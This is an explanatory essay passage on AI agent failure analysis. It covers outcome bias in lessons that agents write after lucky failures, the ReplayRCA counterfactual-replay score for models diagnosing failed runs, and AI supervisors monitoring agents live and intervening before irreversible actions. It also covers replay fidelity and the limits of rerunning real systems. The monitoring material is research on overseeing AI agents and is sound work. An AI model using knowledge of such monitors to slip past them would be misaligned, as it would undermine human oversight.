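Many agents write down lessons from their runs and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026) tested whether chance affects those lessons. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent chose between two tools with long track records. One had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The agent chose the better tool, and the experimenter decided whether it worked. A model then wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh copy of that model read the lesson and both tools' full track records, then chose a tool for the next run.

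When the models had a lesson from an unlucky failure of the better tool, they switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The models could see the tools' track records, and the additional failure never changed which tool had the better one.

Results varied widely among the 11 models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of the switching may have been reasonable. When the record had no information on whether failures were independent, a recent failure might have meant that the tool had broken down, and the effect was about 18 percentage points. When the record described each failure as a one-off, the effect was about 4 points.

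Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant note.

The models wrote their lessons using an existing method that has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones. The failure instruction asks for recovery procedures even if the decision was sound. Nakayashiki found that telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for all runs, and allowing the answer that nothing needs to change, cut it to 3.1%. Either part of this second change could be responsible for the larger drop. A company could easily add "no change needed" to its own review form.

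### Restoring the run and changing one action

Counterfactual replay can test a diagnosis that would otherwise rest on somebody's judgement. It restores the situation before a step, changes the action taken there, and runs the agent from that point to check whether the outcome changes. Investigators such as those Dekker criticises could only imagine what would have happened after a different action.

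Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score AI models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from a simulated online shop, where an agent pays refunds, cancels orders, corrects stock records and emails customers. A program checks the final state of the shop's records against the correct one. Each diagnosis goes through these steps:

1. The diagnosing model reads the entire run, learns that it failed, and names one step and one replacement action.
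2. The software rebuilds the shop as it was just before that step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the original exactly.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone to the end. This happens five times, because the agent may act differently each time.
4. As a control, the software restores the same point, repeats the agent's original action, and again lets the agent continue five times.
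5. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the original action.

Canale and Soulis call this score causal repair. As a formula:

causal repair = S(*t*, *a*′) − S(*t*, *a*)

Here *t* is the chosen step, *a* is the action the agent originally took there, *a*′ is the replacement, and S is the share of the five continuations that complete the task. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the replacement and in one of five after the original action, the score is 80% − 20%, or +60 points. The score is negative if the replacement lowers the success rate.

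Step 4 matters because agents often succeed on a second try. When the software restored the runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, a model that picked steps blindly would have received credit for those successes.

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps. The highest score was +51.3 points, from Grok 4.7, and the lowest was +32.3, from Claude Haiku 5.5. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Claude Haiku 5.5's score also rose to +47.4 when it could reason for longer. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model.

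### Diagnoses of one failed refund

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the refunds and sent an email, which the checker marked as missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. When it repeated its original email, it succeeded in one of five.

Three models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order. The agent succeeded three times out of five with the order that two of them chose, and once with the order that the third chose. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent failed every time. Had the agent repeated its original refund, it would have succeeded in three of the five continuations. The replay showed that Gemini's correction did harm, though its explanation may have sounded as plausible as the others.

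A model that can repair a failed run at several different steps has not identified a single cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the company's policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could save the run. Their score measures whether an action would have helped, which is useful to an engineer, but not how much that step was to blame. They say that a study of why agents fail would still need labels for causes.

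The last-step rule does badly under this kind of scoring. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

A single diagnosis is also unreliable. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice and named the same step both times in 74% of them. Its average scores were similar, at +37.1 and +33.5, but its two scores for the same failure differed by 21 points on average. A company could use such a model to find where its agents usually go wrong, but a single diagnosis would be poor grounds for blaming anyone for an incident.

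### Diagnosing afterwards and supervising live

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model that can repair a failed run afterwards could have prevented the failure during the run. Four models both diagnosed the 62 failures and supervised the same runs live, without knowing how they would end.

| Model | Causal repair when diagnosing afterwards | Causal repair when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
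| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse live. The other three models showed no significant difference, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher live. The four models lost about 4 points on average.

This looks like a hindsight advantage for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two conditions differed in more than knowledge of the outcome:

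| | Diagnosing afterwards | Supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knew about the result | The run had failed | Nothing |
| What it could read | The whole run | The run so far and the next action |
| Where it could act | At any step | Just before an action that cannot be undone, such as a refund |
| How often it had to decide | Once | About 17 times in a full run, until it intervened |
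| Which runs it saw | The 62 failures | The same 62, mixed with 25 runs that succeeded |

The restriction on where a live supervisor could act probably explains little of the gap. About 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's diagnoses named a step where a live supervisor could also have acted, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored +48.2 on those.

Its behaviour as a supervisor suggests a better explanation. It intervened in all 62 runs that were going to fail and in only 3 of the 25 that were going to succeed, so it usually picked the right runs. But it could intervene only once per run, and it tended to do so early. In 40% of the failing runs it intervened before the step that it later named when diagnosing the run. About 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors, and the agent could read the right document and still make its mistake afterwards. A diagnoser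 works from the complete run, which includes that mistake.

The advantage may therefore come from seeing the later steps rather than from learning that the run failed. To test this, researchers could give a model complete runs, some failed and some successful, and tell it the result in only half the cases. Canale and Soulis propose a different experiment, which limits the diagnosing model to the steps available to a live supervisor. That would give the model and the supervisor the same choices, but the model would still know the result and the later steps.

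GPT-6.1 Sol could often name the right correction afterwards for runs it had failed to save live. So if an AI model reads the payment log and picks out the moment when the clerk should have stopped the agent, that is weak evidence that she could have recognized it that afternoon. A fairer comparison would be with a supervisor watching the same run live, among many others.

The share of failures would also have to be realistic, as with OpenAI's monitor. In the experiment, 62 of the 87 runs were going to fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best live supervisor, intervened in 59 of those 62 runs and in 2 of the 25 successful ones. If only one run in 40 failed, the same rates would make about three in four of its interventions unnecessary. Unnecessary interventions did little harm in the simulated shop, because the agent usually still completed the task. They would be more disruptive for a company that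 had to stop a payment and phone a supplier each time.

### When a restored run differs from the original

A replay is evidence about the original run only if it restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored copy can pass an obvious check and still be wrong. They took 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored each state five times, and compared the copies with each other and with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no AI model could add variation.

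The five copies agreed with each other for all 24 states, but they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment drew its random failures from a long list of numbers, and the saved state did not include the current position in that list, so every copy began at the same wrong place. When the researchers saved and restored the position too, all the copies matched the original.

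Researchers therefore have to compare the copies with an unedited run, not only with each other. The final grades never differed in this experiment, so anyone who checked only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change what an AI agent does. They found that several existing replay methods do not report how closely their restored runs match the originals. One is *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which reruns a step many times to see how much it changes the chance of success. Its author had tested it only on synthetic examples.

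Canale and Soulis avoid this problem because their simulated shop has no random failures and their software checks every repeated result against the record.

A reviewer does not always need an exact replay. Suppose an agent uses a tool that works 90% of the time, and it fails because its server is down for a minute. An alternative tool works 60% of the time. If the replay restores that minute exactly, the first tool fails every time, and switching to the alternative raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. If the replay lets the server's availability vary, switching lowers the success rate by 30 points, from 90% to 60%. The exact replay identifies what would have saved this run, but using it to judge the agent's choice would be outcome bias, and a lesson based on it would recommend the worse tool. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to state whether a claim requires an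 exact replay or only one with the same range of outcomes.

Canale and Soulis largely excluded bad luck from their test by selecting failures that the agent repeated. They kept 62 of 124 clean failures. In the others, the agent succeeded on both of two further attempts or recovered too often when restarted. Those failures had no stable fault for a model to find, so a review of one might reasonably conclude that no change was needed.

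### What nobody can rerun

Most live systems cannot be returned to the state they were in just before a mistake. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that AI models can act differently on each attempt, that tools return noisy results, and that agents change things in outside services. Current testing software gives developers little help in reproducing a failure. A company cannot unsend an email or reset a bank's records to an earlier date, and its model supplier may have changed the model since. It can replay the run in a simulation of its systems, but must then show that the simulation behaves like the original in the ways that mattered.

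A person's earlier state is even harder to restore. The company could rebuild the agent's side of the payment run up to the warning, but the clerk now knows about the theft and can't return to her earlier state of mind. A colleague could take her place, but would first need to see 39 harmless warnings to expect the same of the fortieth. Even then, the colleague would know that somebody was watching.

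If the company could replay the afternoon perfectly, with the clerk phoning the supplier instead of clicking "continue", the supplier would deny changing banks and the £40,000 would be safe. The replay would confirm that a call would have prevented the theft, but it would not show whether she had enough reason to call, because whoever chose the replacement action already knew that the invoice was forged.
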